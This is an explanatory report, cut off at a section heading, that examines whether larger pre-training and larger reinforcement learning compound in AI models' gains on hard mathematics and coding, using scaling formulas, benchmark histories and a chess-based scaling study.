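# Did larger pre-training and larger reinforcement learning compound in AI's gains on hard mathematics and coding?

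## The two stages of training, and what compounding would mean

Large language models write text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Reasoning models are language models trained further to work through a problem in writing before answering it. OpenAI introduced the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024, and progress in mathematics and programming has been very fast since then. Patel (2026) describes the progress in mathematics in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and solved hardly any high-school competition problems in 2024, but they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. By the autumn of 2026 an AI had solved, in 88 hours, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each.

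Developers train these models in two main stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text and code. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts problems, and software adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Both stages have grown, methods have improved, and models now spend much longer on each answer. Researchers disagree about which of these changes contributed most to the gains in mathematics and coding. They also disagree about whether the two stages compound, meaning that enlarging either stage makes the other more productive. If the stages compound, forecasts based on enlarging each one alone would underestimate the gain from enlarging both.

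### How developers build a reasoning model

During pre-training, the model takes in the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the token that actually follows would have received a higher probability. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on the company's first in-house reasoning model, describes pre-training on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, books, papers, news and public code, using about 8,000 processors. The company then trained the model on another 3.55 trillion tokens, weighted towards science, mathematics and programming, in a stage called "mid-training".

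This stage produces the base model. Developers track its quality with the pre-training loss, also called log-perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts text it has not seen, on average. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. If that probability is 10%, the loss on this token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.1, or 2.3; if it is 50%, the loss is 0.7. The pre-training loss is the average over all the tokens in a test set, and lower is better.

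These scores are comparable only under fixed conditions, because some text is easier to predict than other text and because the score depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If the tokenizer cuts longer pieces, each one is harder to guess and the loss per token rises, though the model may understand the text just as well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) lists this as one of the measure's two obvious problems; the other is that it covers only pre-training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes how OpenAI partly avoided the difficulty by testing 13 of its base models on one fixed set of its own code. Those 13 can be compared with each other, but not with a rival company's models.

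Pre-training gives a base model a great deal of knowledge but does not train it to work through a long problem. The usual next step is a short round of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model again learns to predict the next token, but on a small collection of worked solutions with the reasoning written out. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training, fine-tuning and then RL as the standard pipeline. However, Microsoft AI started RL on a model that had not been trained on any reasoning traces, and used fine-tuning between RL runs to pass on what the model had learned in one run to its next version.

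RL needs a reward, a number that rates each attempt. For chatbots, developers have long used ratings from a separate model trained to imitate human preferences. Reasoning models depend more on verifiable tasks, whose answers software can check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives this automatic checking as one reason RL became central to the reasoning systems of 2024 to 2026. In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with the known one. In competitive programming, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. For larger software tasks, Microsoft AI took bug fixes from public projects and hid the tests that came with them. The model earned the reward if its own fix made the failing tests pass without breaking the others.

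The adjustment works by comparison. In Microsoft AI's version the model makes 128 attempts at the same problem, and the software gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 32 of the 128 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. (The company also made small corrections for length and language.) The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software makes the tokens of the right attempts somewhat more probable and those of the wrong ones somewhat less. Over thousands of such steps, the model becomes more likely to work in ways that lead to correct answers.

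But if all 128 attempts fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. Microsoft AI therefore trained only on problems that the current model solved between 10% and 80% of the time. The simplest reason to suspect that the two stages interact is that a better base model will sometimes solve problems that a worse one never does, and RL can work only on problems the model sometimes solves. We can't infer the size of the effect from this, because a developer with a weak base model can still start with easier problems and work up to harder ones.

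RL once took much less compute than pre-training. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, used 100,000 processor-hours on RL for its R1-Zero model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts this at 3.75% of the model's pre-training compute.

### Thinking time and repeated attempts

The finished model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, trying an approach, checking a step, and perhaps switching to another approach. Every token requires computation, so a model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning uses at least a hundred times as much inference compute as it would for 1,000. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) compares increasing training compute to an employer giving staff more years of education, and increasing inference compute to giving them more hours for each task.

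In practice, training compute and the compute used to answer each question rise together. Microsoft AI capped its model's output at 8,000 tokens early in RL, then repeatedly doubled the cap until it reached 128,000. It also penalised long answers less on hard problems than on easy ones. After a long RL run, a model is therefore better trained and also tends to give longer answers. Comparing benchmark scores before and after the run mixes up the two effects unless the evaluator holds answer length fixed.

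A user can also spend inference compute on repeated attempts at the same problem. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves 30 of 100 problems on the first attempt and 60 at least once in 16 attempts, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@16 is 60%. The two can differ widely. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁶).

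Pass@k is useful in practice mainly when there is a way to pick out the right answer. Forethought notes that running a model hundreds of times and keeping the best result makes sense in fields where results are easy to check. Researchers also use pass@k to study what a model could do before RL, and they disagree about whether RL raises pass@k at large k or only pass@1.

### Stacking and compounding

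Let S stand for a model's ability on some scale, P for its pre-training compute and R for its RL compute. If the stages merely stack, then

S = a log P + b log R

where a and b are constants. The logarithms are there because returns diminish: with logarithms to base 10, every tenfold increase in pre-training compute adds the same amount, a, and every tenfold increase in RL compute adds b. If the stages compound, there is a further term:

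S = a log P + b log R + c (log P)(log R), with c greater than zero

If we measure both budgets as multiples of their starting values, both logarithms begin at zero. Multiplying only the pre-training budget by ten then adds a, multiplying only the RL budget by ten adds b, and multiplying both by ten adds a + b + c. The c term is the extra gain from increasing both budgets together. When both budgets reach a hundred times their starting values, the separate contributions double to 2a and 2b, while the extra gain quadruples to 4c.

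Under stacking, a tenfold increase in RL adds b, whatever base model it starts from. Under compounding, it adds b + c log P, so when c is positive the gain is larger on a base model that had more pre-training. The constant c could also be negative, if a larger base model already does much of what RL would have taught it. Compounding here describes how the two inputs combine, not growth over time as in compound interest.

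There is decent evidence for the shape of the two separate terms. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the best benchmark scores attainable at each pre-training budget and modelled them as an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute. Khatri and colleagues did something similar for RL, in a study that used more than 400,000 processor-hours. In their formula, if the pass rate starts from zero and has a ceiling of 100%, it follows

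pass rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (C₀/C)ᴮ)

where C is RL compute, C₀ the amount at which the pass rate reaches half, and B a constant for steepness. Dividing the pass rate by the failure rate gives the odds of success, which come to (C/C₀)ᴮ. The logarithm of the odds is then B (log C − log C₀), a straight line in log compute, just as the b log R term requires. So the formulas are most natural when S is measured in log-odds. The straight line is an idealisation: the fitted ceiling for the best recipe in the study was 61%, not 100%, and log-odds flatten out as a model approaches a ceiling of that kind.

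Both formulas also assume that methods stay fixed, but every laboratory changes its methods. Microsoft AI tracks what it calls efficiency gain, the factor by which an older design's training cost would have to increase to match a newer design's performance. Between the second and fourth versions of its base model, the gain was 1.69. In the formulas, this has the same effect as raising P by 69%, without the added cost.

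### Why a steep jump is weak evidence

Suppose a model solves 5% of the problems on a hard test, which corresponds to log-odds of −2.94. Suppose also that enlarging pre-training and enlarging RL each add 1.5 to its log-odds of success, and that the two do not interact. Either enlargement alone raises the log-odds to −1.44, a score of about 19%. Both together raise them to 0.06, a score of about 51%.

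Here c is zero by construction, but the test scores still look like compounding. Each stage alone gains 14 points, while the two together gain 46. The extra 18 points come from the percentage scale, because a given step in log-odds moves the score much less near 0% than near 50%.

Another alternative, besides log-odds, is the logarithm of accuracy, which measures gains by the factor by which the score rose. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a simple power law describes this logarithm well on several popular benchmarks. Each stage alone multiplies the score by 3.8. If the two factors multiplied together, both stages would bring the score to 73%, well above the actual 51%. The same four scores therefore support three different conclusions, depending on the scale used.

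| Scale | Gain from either stage alone | Sum of the separate gains | Gain from both together | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 14 | 28 | 46 | Compounding |
| Log-odds | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Stacking |
| Natural logarithm of the score | 1.34 | 2.68 | 2.33 | Less than stacking |

The 46-point gain is still real, and someone who mainly wants more problems solved would be right to pay for both larger pre-training and larger RL. But a steep rise on a benchmark alone does not show that one stage made the other more productive, and a claim of compounding means little unless it specifies the scale on which gains are measured. This applies even to careful work such as that of Shen and colleagues, who fitted a joint law for the two stages. They measured the return to RL in points of pass@1, and they caution that their slopes shrink on easy tests that the stronger models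 have nearly mastered.

Some results would hold on any scoring scale. For example, if RL did nothing for a weakly pre-trained model and a lot for a strong one, no rescaling of the scores could make the two effects equal, provided the test was easy enough to detect a gain in the weak model. To find such a result, a researcher needs scores for four models: one with small pre-training and RL budgets, one with both budgets large, one with only the pre-training budget large, and one with only the RL budget large. A series of commercial releases in which both budgets rise each time provides only the first two.

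### Four explanations

The explanations differ over which term in the formulas explains most of the gains. One is that the stages reinforce each other, so that c is positive and large enough to matter; Shen and colleagues found that RL improved models faster when they had more pre-training. A second is that pre-training sets the level of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), takes a similar view in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that the other methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor. A third credits RL and longer thinking with most of the gains. Don't Worry About the Vase explains OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 this way, while Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that faster progress roughly coincided with reasoning models and a greater focus on RL. The fourth is that better methods mattered more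 than bigger budgets, because laboratories learned to get the same ability from much less compute.

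## How much ability and training budgets grew, 2023 to 2026

All four explanations have to fit the same history, in which the results are well documented but the training budgets are not. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute from its March 2023 technical report, and most of the leading American companies have disclosed little since. The public figures consist of full accounts from a few developers, ratios without absolute amounts, and estimates by outsiders.

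### From competition problems to open problems

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a 15-problem exam for strong high-school students, with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, its September 2024 announcement of o1, OpenAI reported that its earlier model GPT-4o averaged 12% on that year's AIME. o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, and 83% when it made 64 attempts and gave the most common answer. By 2026, models had little left to gain on this test. Microsoft AI reported that MAI-Thinking-1, which is far from the largest model of its time, scored 97.0% on the 2025 exams and 94.5% on the 2026 exams.

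The International Mathematical Olympiad is harder and requires full proofs. In July 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took the systems up to three days. A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold. These models worked in ordinary English and within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours per session.

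AI's gains extended to research problems in 2026. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows barely faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*.

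OpenAI then solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for three-dimensional fluid flow always have smooth solutions. This is the Millennium Prize problem that Patel says took 88 hours. On 6 October the company released many more results from the same internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Palazzolo, in *How OpenAI Beat Math*, counted 722 papers in the release. One of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving problems with no known fast algorithm. Aaronson (October 2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

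OpenAI also gave a rare figure for inference compute. The average result took about as much as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. That is small by the standards of mathematical research. Because the figure is an average over results, it doesn't show how much compute the model used on problems it failed to solve, and the hardest results may have taken far more. OpenAI published separate statistics on how many problems the model attempted.

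The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November 2026 and wrote that he had found it "working with Claude". The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and no paper accompanied it to explain it.

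Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), describes four checks, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had proposed eight days before the announcement:

- The statement had to be the real Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge had used the version already in Lean's library, which specialists had examined long before.
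- The code had to compile in full. This took about 100 gigabytes of memory, and dozens of people managed it.
- Nobody could have slipped in an altered definition or an extra axiom. Two separate tools compared the proved statement with a clean copy and found no difference.
- Lean itself had to be free of a relevant bug. Checkers exported the proof as a 61.6-gigabyte file and ran it through several independently written programs. One of these accepted it in under 28 minutes.

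The proof is sound, but it is a poor measure of what a model can do alone. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, first in an easier setting and then in one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credited Claude with a key suggestion near the end. The proof also leaves open how much of mathematics consists of finding proofs.

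The older competition scores are more useful than these famous results for working out what caused the gains. OpenAI tested o1 and GPT-4o on the same problems, so we can at least compare the two models. Each solution to a famous open problem is a single success, often by an unreleased model with undisclosed training, and nobody ran a smaller version of that model on the same problem to see whether it would have failed.

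### From short fixes to day-long tasks

Coding models started from a similarly low level. SWE-bench, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives a model a real problem report from a public software project and asks for a fix that passes the project's tests. In their first trials the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96%. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that human reviewers had judged fair. That October, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of them. This model did not write out a long chain of thought before answering, so coding scores were already rising before reasoning models became common, though Anthropic may still have used RL to train it.

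A commenter in a LessWrong thread started by tdo (*tdko's Shortform*, 2025) put the best scores at about 64% in April 2025 and 75% in August. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. In February 2026 OpenAI said that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). Memorised answers inflate scores and faulty tests lower them. The early rise, from 2% to about half, is too large for either fault to explain, but differences of a few points between late models mean little.

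Newer tests set a higher standard. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a model's code changes on whether the project's maintainer would accept them. Anthropic's November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest of the models compared.

A longer series comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve of the model's success rate against human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, since models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

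| METR published | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes |
| April 2025 | o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | best public models, on new tasks | up to 27 hours |

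From the first row to the last, the horizon grew about 32-fold in 20 months, doubling every four months on average. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave slower rates for earlier periods, with doubling times of about 210 days historically (about 3.3-fold growth a year), 185 days in 2024 (about 3.9-fold) and 135 days in the first part of 2025 (about 6.5-fold).

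The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its January 2026 suite had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. The 27-hour figure comes from a new and harder set of tasks, so it is not fully comparable with the earlier figures.

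ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) recalculated the series, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were all too high or all too low by the typical difference between people, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

Doubling the time horizon does not always require the same gain in ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models covered most of the range from 2 to 30 minutes in 2023 and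 2024, so the acceleration in ability since then is probably greater than the doubling times suggest.

It is also an acceleration in a particular kind of work, since METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. METR found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Epoch AI cautioned that the acceleration around the first reasoning models may have been smaller on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

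The timing fits an explanation based on RL, though no single release clearly marks when RL took effect. Ryan Greenblatt had thought it plausible that much larger RL runs would raise time horizons to eight hours by August 2025. Horizons had reached a little over two hours by then, and he concluded that large increases in RL had not led to "any very large jumps". They passed eight hours about six months later.

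### Pre-training budgets

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's pre-training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without disclosing how many operations its pre-training took, but said that it was the company's largest model so far and that the improvement came from scaling up pre-training. GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, so it is the closest public example of larger pre-training without much RL on verifiable tasks. In OpenAI's announcement, it scored 36.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o and 87.3% for o3-mini, a much smaller reasoning model.

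GPT-4.5 was expensive to run, and OpenAI withdrew it from its service for developers within five months. Edelman, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, estimated that GPT-5 took less compute in total, mainly because OpenAI focused on RL on a smaller base model. In November 2025, SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reported that OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pre-training run for a widely deployed new model since GPT-4o, in May 2024.

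If these reports are right, OpenAI's gains on mathematics and coding between late 2024 and late 2025 owed little to larger pre-training. Its base models may still have improved, because better data and methods can improve a base model without more computing power. The loss figures OpenAI later published for 13 of its base models are more direct evidence of whether they improved.

Outside estimates of this kind deserve some caution. They usually rely on a company's chip supply, the price and speed of its models, or the models' benchmark scores. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high.

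### Reinforcement learning budgets

DeepSeek is the only laboratory near the frontier that published figures for both pre-training and reinforcement learning (RL). Pre-training V3, the base model for R1-Zero, took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800 processors, so the 3.75% that Khatri and colleagues cite for R1-Zero is RL's processor time as a share of pre-training's. A processor usually performs fewer useful operations per hour when generating text, as RL requires, than when training on it, so RL's share measured in arithmetic operations was probably lower.

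Other companies' RL budgets also seem to have been small at that point, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that every company was still spending little on RL. That left room for very fast growth, because an RL budget that starts at 3.75% of the cost of pre-training can grow about 27-fold before the two are equal.

OpenAI said in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, in April 2025, that it had increased both RL training compute and inference-time reasoning compute by an order of magnitude while developing o3, but it did not disclose the amounts. When xAI announced Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used a cluster of 200,000 processors to run RL on Grok 3 "at pretraining scale". It did not publish an amount either. If xAI's claim is taken literally, RL compute went from a few per cent of the pre-training budget to a comparable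 size in about six months, though at different companies.

| Training run | Public figure | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, pre-training | about 2 × 10²⁵ operations | outside estimate |
| DeepSeek-V3, pre-training | 2.664 million H800 hours | disclosed |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, RL | about 100,000 H800 hours | disclosed |
| GPT-4.5, pre-training | OpenAI's largest up to February 2025 | disclosed ranking, no amount |
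| o3, RL | about ten times o1's | disclosed ratio, no amount |
| Grok 4, RL | "pretraining scale" | disclosed description, no amount |
| MAI-Thinking-1, pre- and mid-training | about 7 × 10²⁴ operations | calculated from disclosed size and data |

### A documented recipe

The last row comes from Microsoft AI's unusually complete report. The base model has about a trillion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts" that uses only some of them for each token. Most of the parameters sit in every second layer, where each token passes through only 8 of the layer's 512 blocks. About 35 billion parameters are therefore active for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so training on 33.55 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. The company says it used about 20% of its processors' theoretical speed. At that rate, its roughly 8,000 processors would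 have needed about two and a half weeks for the main run.

This is about a third of the estimate for GPT-4. So a 2026 model, probably with a smaller pre-training run than GPT-4's, got nearly full marks on a competition that models of GPT-4's generation mostly failed. More pre-training compute cannot account for that improvement, which leaves better data, a better design, RL and longer answers as possible explanations.

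Microsoft AI also compared base models by their loss per byte of text, so that differences between tokenizers wouldn't affect the results. On four private test sets, MAI-Base-1 predicted text better than most recent open models with a similar number of active parameters, but worse than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.4 times as many. An older Microsoft model with 23 billion active parameters beat DeepSeek's V3.2 base model, which has 37 billion.

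For RL, the company trained three specialist models from the same starting point: one for science, mathematics and competitive programming, one for software work with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then fine-tuned a single model on worked examples from all three and finished with a short round of further RL. Mathematics made up 58.5% of the problems for the first specialist, physics 13.2% and chemistry 10.9%. A third of the problems originally asked for proofs, and the company rewrote them as questions with a definite answer, presumably because those are easier to check.

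The report describes RL runs of thousands of steps, and its settings allow a rough estimate of their size. Each step used up to 7,040 sequences. If all of them reached the final limit of 128,000 tokens, a step would cover 0.9 billion tokens, and a thousand steps would cover 0.9 trillion, or 3% of the 30 trillion in the main pre-training run. Much of the training used shorter limits, which lowers the total. But generating the attempts also took computation, including those the company discarded because the problem was too easy or too hard. The RL was therefore substantial, but these settings do not suggest that it was much larger than pre-training.

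### Why this history cannot apportion the credit

Microsoft AI's graph of its mathematics run rises over thousands of steps, but it doesn't show how much RL alone contributed. During the run, the company also replaced the base model with newer versions, raised the limit on answer length 16-fold, and improved its algorithms and software. OpenAI's improvement from o1 to o3 can't be attributed to training alone either, because training and inference compute both rose about tenfold.

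DeepSeek's experiment was cleaner because R1-Zero started from a fixed base model. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during RL. Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, so the gain combines better reasoning with longer reasoning. Because the experiment used only one base model, it can show that RL helped but not whether RL would have helped more with larger pre-training.

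The scores from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 announcement come closest to the four-model comparison needed to test whether larger pre-training and larger RL compound. If GPT-4o represents small budgets for both stages, GPT-4.5 represents large pre-training and o3-mini represents large RL, the missing fourth model is one with large budgets for both. On the AIME, GPT-4.5 gained 1.7 over GPT-4o in log-odds, and o3-mini gained 4.2. If these gains simply add, the fourth model would score 97.5%. Compounding would mean a higher score, but the AIME has so few problems that it could hardly detect the difference.

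SWE-bench Verified leaves more room for scores to rise. The same announcement gives GPT-4o 30.7%, GPT-4.5 38.0% and o3-mini 61.0%. If the gains from pre-training and RL simply add, a model combining GPT-4.5's base model with o3-mini's RL would score about 68%. Later OpenAI models scored higher than that, but with newer methods and more RL. No score for the combined model is public, and the comparison would be imprecise even with one, because OpenAI has not said what base model o3-mini started from.

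## The case that each stage makes the other pay more

Researchers have trained families of much smaller models in place of the missing commercial model, varying both the pre-training and RL budgets. In some of these experiments, RL raised scores faster when it started from a better base model. This is compounding if we measure gains by the number of problems solved, but the evidence is much more mixed on other scales.

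### Why a better base model gives RL more to learn from

RL needs some successful attempts to learn from, and a weak base model may produce very few. With eight attempts at each problem, a model with a 3.5% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once on about 25% of problems. A model with a 0.5% chance will do so on only about 4%, and it learns nothing from the rest. With 128 attempts per problem, as Microsoft AI used, the figures rise to 99% and 47%, but this takes 16 times as much computation. A better base model therefore gets more usable training out of the same RL budget.

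*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether reinforcement learning depends on how often a model already succeeds. The researchers rewarded models only for producing one exact film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned the task. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. Because the two models also differed in other ways, the researchers then changed the starting probability within a single model. Copies fine-tuned to produce the quotation more often learned quickly, and copies trained to avoid it failed. The researchers found a similar bottleneck on a problem from the 2025 AIME.

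The bottleneck depends on the reward being all or nothing. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for text that came close to the quotation, RL could teach a model something it had almost never produced. For the AIME problem, they had another language model give credit for five intermediate results. That was practical because they were studying one problem and knew its solution in detail. A lab training on many thousands of problems usually has only the final answers, so it depends more on what the base model can already do.

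*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also gives the idea some theoretical support. It studies coverage, which is how much probability a model gives to good answers. For tasks where only the final answer matters, the measure is how often a good answer is at least N times less likely under the model than under an ideal source of answers. If this is rare, sampling on the order of N attempts will usually produce a good answer. The paper proves that learning to predict the next token also tends to improve coverage, which would explain why pre-training prepares a model for RL even though it doesn't directly train it to solve problems. The proof assumes that the questions in pre-training and in later training come from the same distribution, which is only roughly true in practice.

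Supervised training can also supply the first successes, without larger pre-training. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained three small language models on artificial tasks that combine several simple operations. Some of the models could carry out every operation reliably but gained nothing from RL, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest amount of supervised training on combined operations was enough to make RL work. Qu also cites evidence from Kang and colleagues that a model that scores higher than another before RL can score lower than it afterward.

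### A joint law from chess

The chess study by Shen and colleagues is the most complete experiment on the scale of both pre-training and reinforcement learning. They chose chess because they could repeat the whole training process many times with little compute and check every answer exactly. They pre-trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 52 billion tokens of games between people on the website Lichess. They excluded any game containing a position from their test puzzles.

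The later stages imitated those of a reasoning model. In fine-tuning, the models learned to "reason" by writing out several possible continuations of a position, entirely in chess moves, and then choosing one. In RL, they attempted puzzles with a single correct solution and earned a reward of 1 only if every move was right. The researchers ran RL on models of four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), each with 8 to 11 different amounts of pre-training, for 36 combinations in total.

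They then fitted one formula to the results on 554 puzzles of medium difficulty:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C_RL − log C_ref)

The logarithms are to base 10, and the symbols mean the following:

- R is pass@1 after RL, as a fraction between 0 and 1.
- L is the pre-training loss on human games the model had not seen.
- N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pre-training tokens.
- C_RL is the compute spent on RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount, which the researchers set at 10²⁰ operations.
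- f(L) is the score the model reaches with the reference amount of RL.
- g(N, T) is the increase in score from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

Shen and colleagues found that g increased with pre-training. If it were the same for every model, the gains from the two stages would only add together. When they refitted the law four times, leaving out one model size each time, the coefficient on log T was between 0.016 and 0.019. So with ten times as many pre-training tokens, each tenfold increase in RL added about 1.7 percentage points more. This coefficient corresponds to the constant c in the earlier formula for compounding, with tokens in place of pre-training compute. Model size also raised g, but with only about half as much weight.

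The first part of the law fits better than the second. The rank correlation between pre-training loss and score, which measures how closely the two orderings of the models match, rose in strength from 0.93 at an RL budget of 10¹⁶ operations to 0.99 at 10²⁰. At the larger budget, the models' scores followed the order of their pre-training losses almost exactly. The correlation between log T and the slope g was 0.84, which is strong but leaves a good deal unexplained. The researchers suggest that details of the optimiser or differences in the training data may account for some of the remaining variation.

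They also tested the law by predicting each of the 36 runs from the other 35. The typical error was 1.0 percentage point when they used the measured pre-training loss, and 1.9 points when they had to predict the loss as well. When they predicted the 680-million-parameter runs from the smaller models, the error was 4.8 points, about three times the error for any other size. That is the only direct test of extending the law to larger models, and the error is large compared with the 1.7-point effect.

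### How much compute RL should get

Using the law, Shen and colleagues calculated the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between the stages. At small budgets, it was better to keep pre-training, because the extra RL made possible by stopping early did not make up for a weaker starting point. RL's best share grew with the budget, from about 20% where the 50-million-parameter model was the best choice to about 28% where the 680-million-parameter model was. Scores hardly change near the optimum, so the exact split matters little.

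These shares count arithmetic operations. For each token of an attempt, RL in this study took about ten operations per parameter: two to generate the token, two to compare the model with an earlier version of itself, and six to train on the token. Pre-training takes six. As with R1-Zero, RL's share of processor time would probably be higher than its share of operations.

A rising RL share looks like further evidence of compounding, but it has another possible cause. Under the stacking formula, the best ratio of RL to pre-training compute is b/a at every budget. With an interaction, it becomes

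R/P = (b + c log P) ÷ (a + c log R)

where R and P are the two compute budgets, as in the earlier formulas. If pre-training starts out as the more valuable stage (a greater than b), this ratio moves towards one as both budgets grow, so RL's share rises. But it would also rise without any interaction if the returns to pre-training diminished faster than the returns to RL. In the chess study, pre-training loss cannot fall below about 0.41, so f(L) eventually levels off. Shen and colleagues themselves attribute the shift to diminishing returns from pre-training.

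### The same pattern in mathematics

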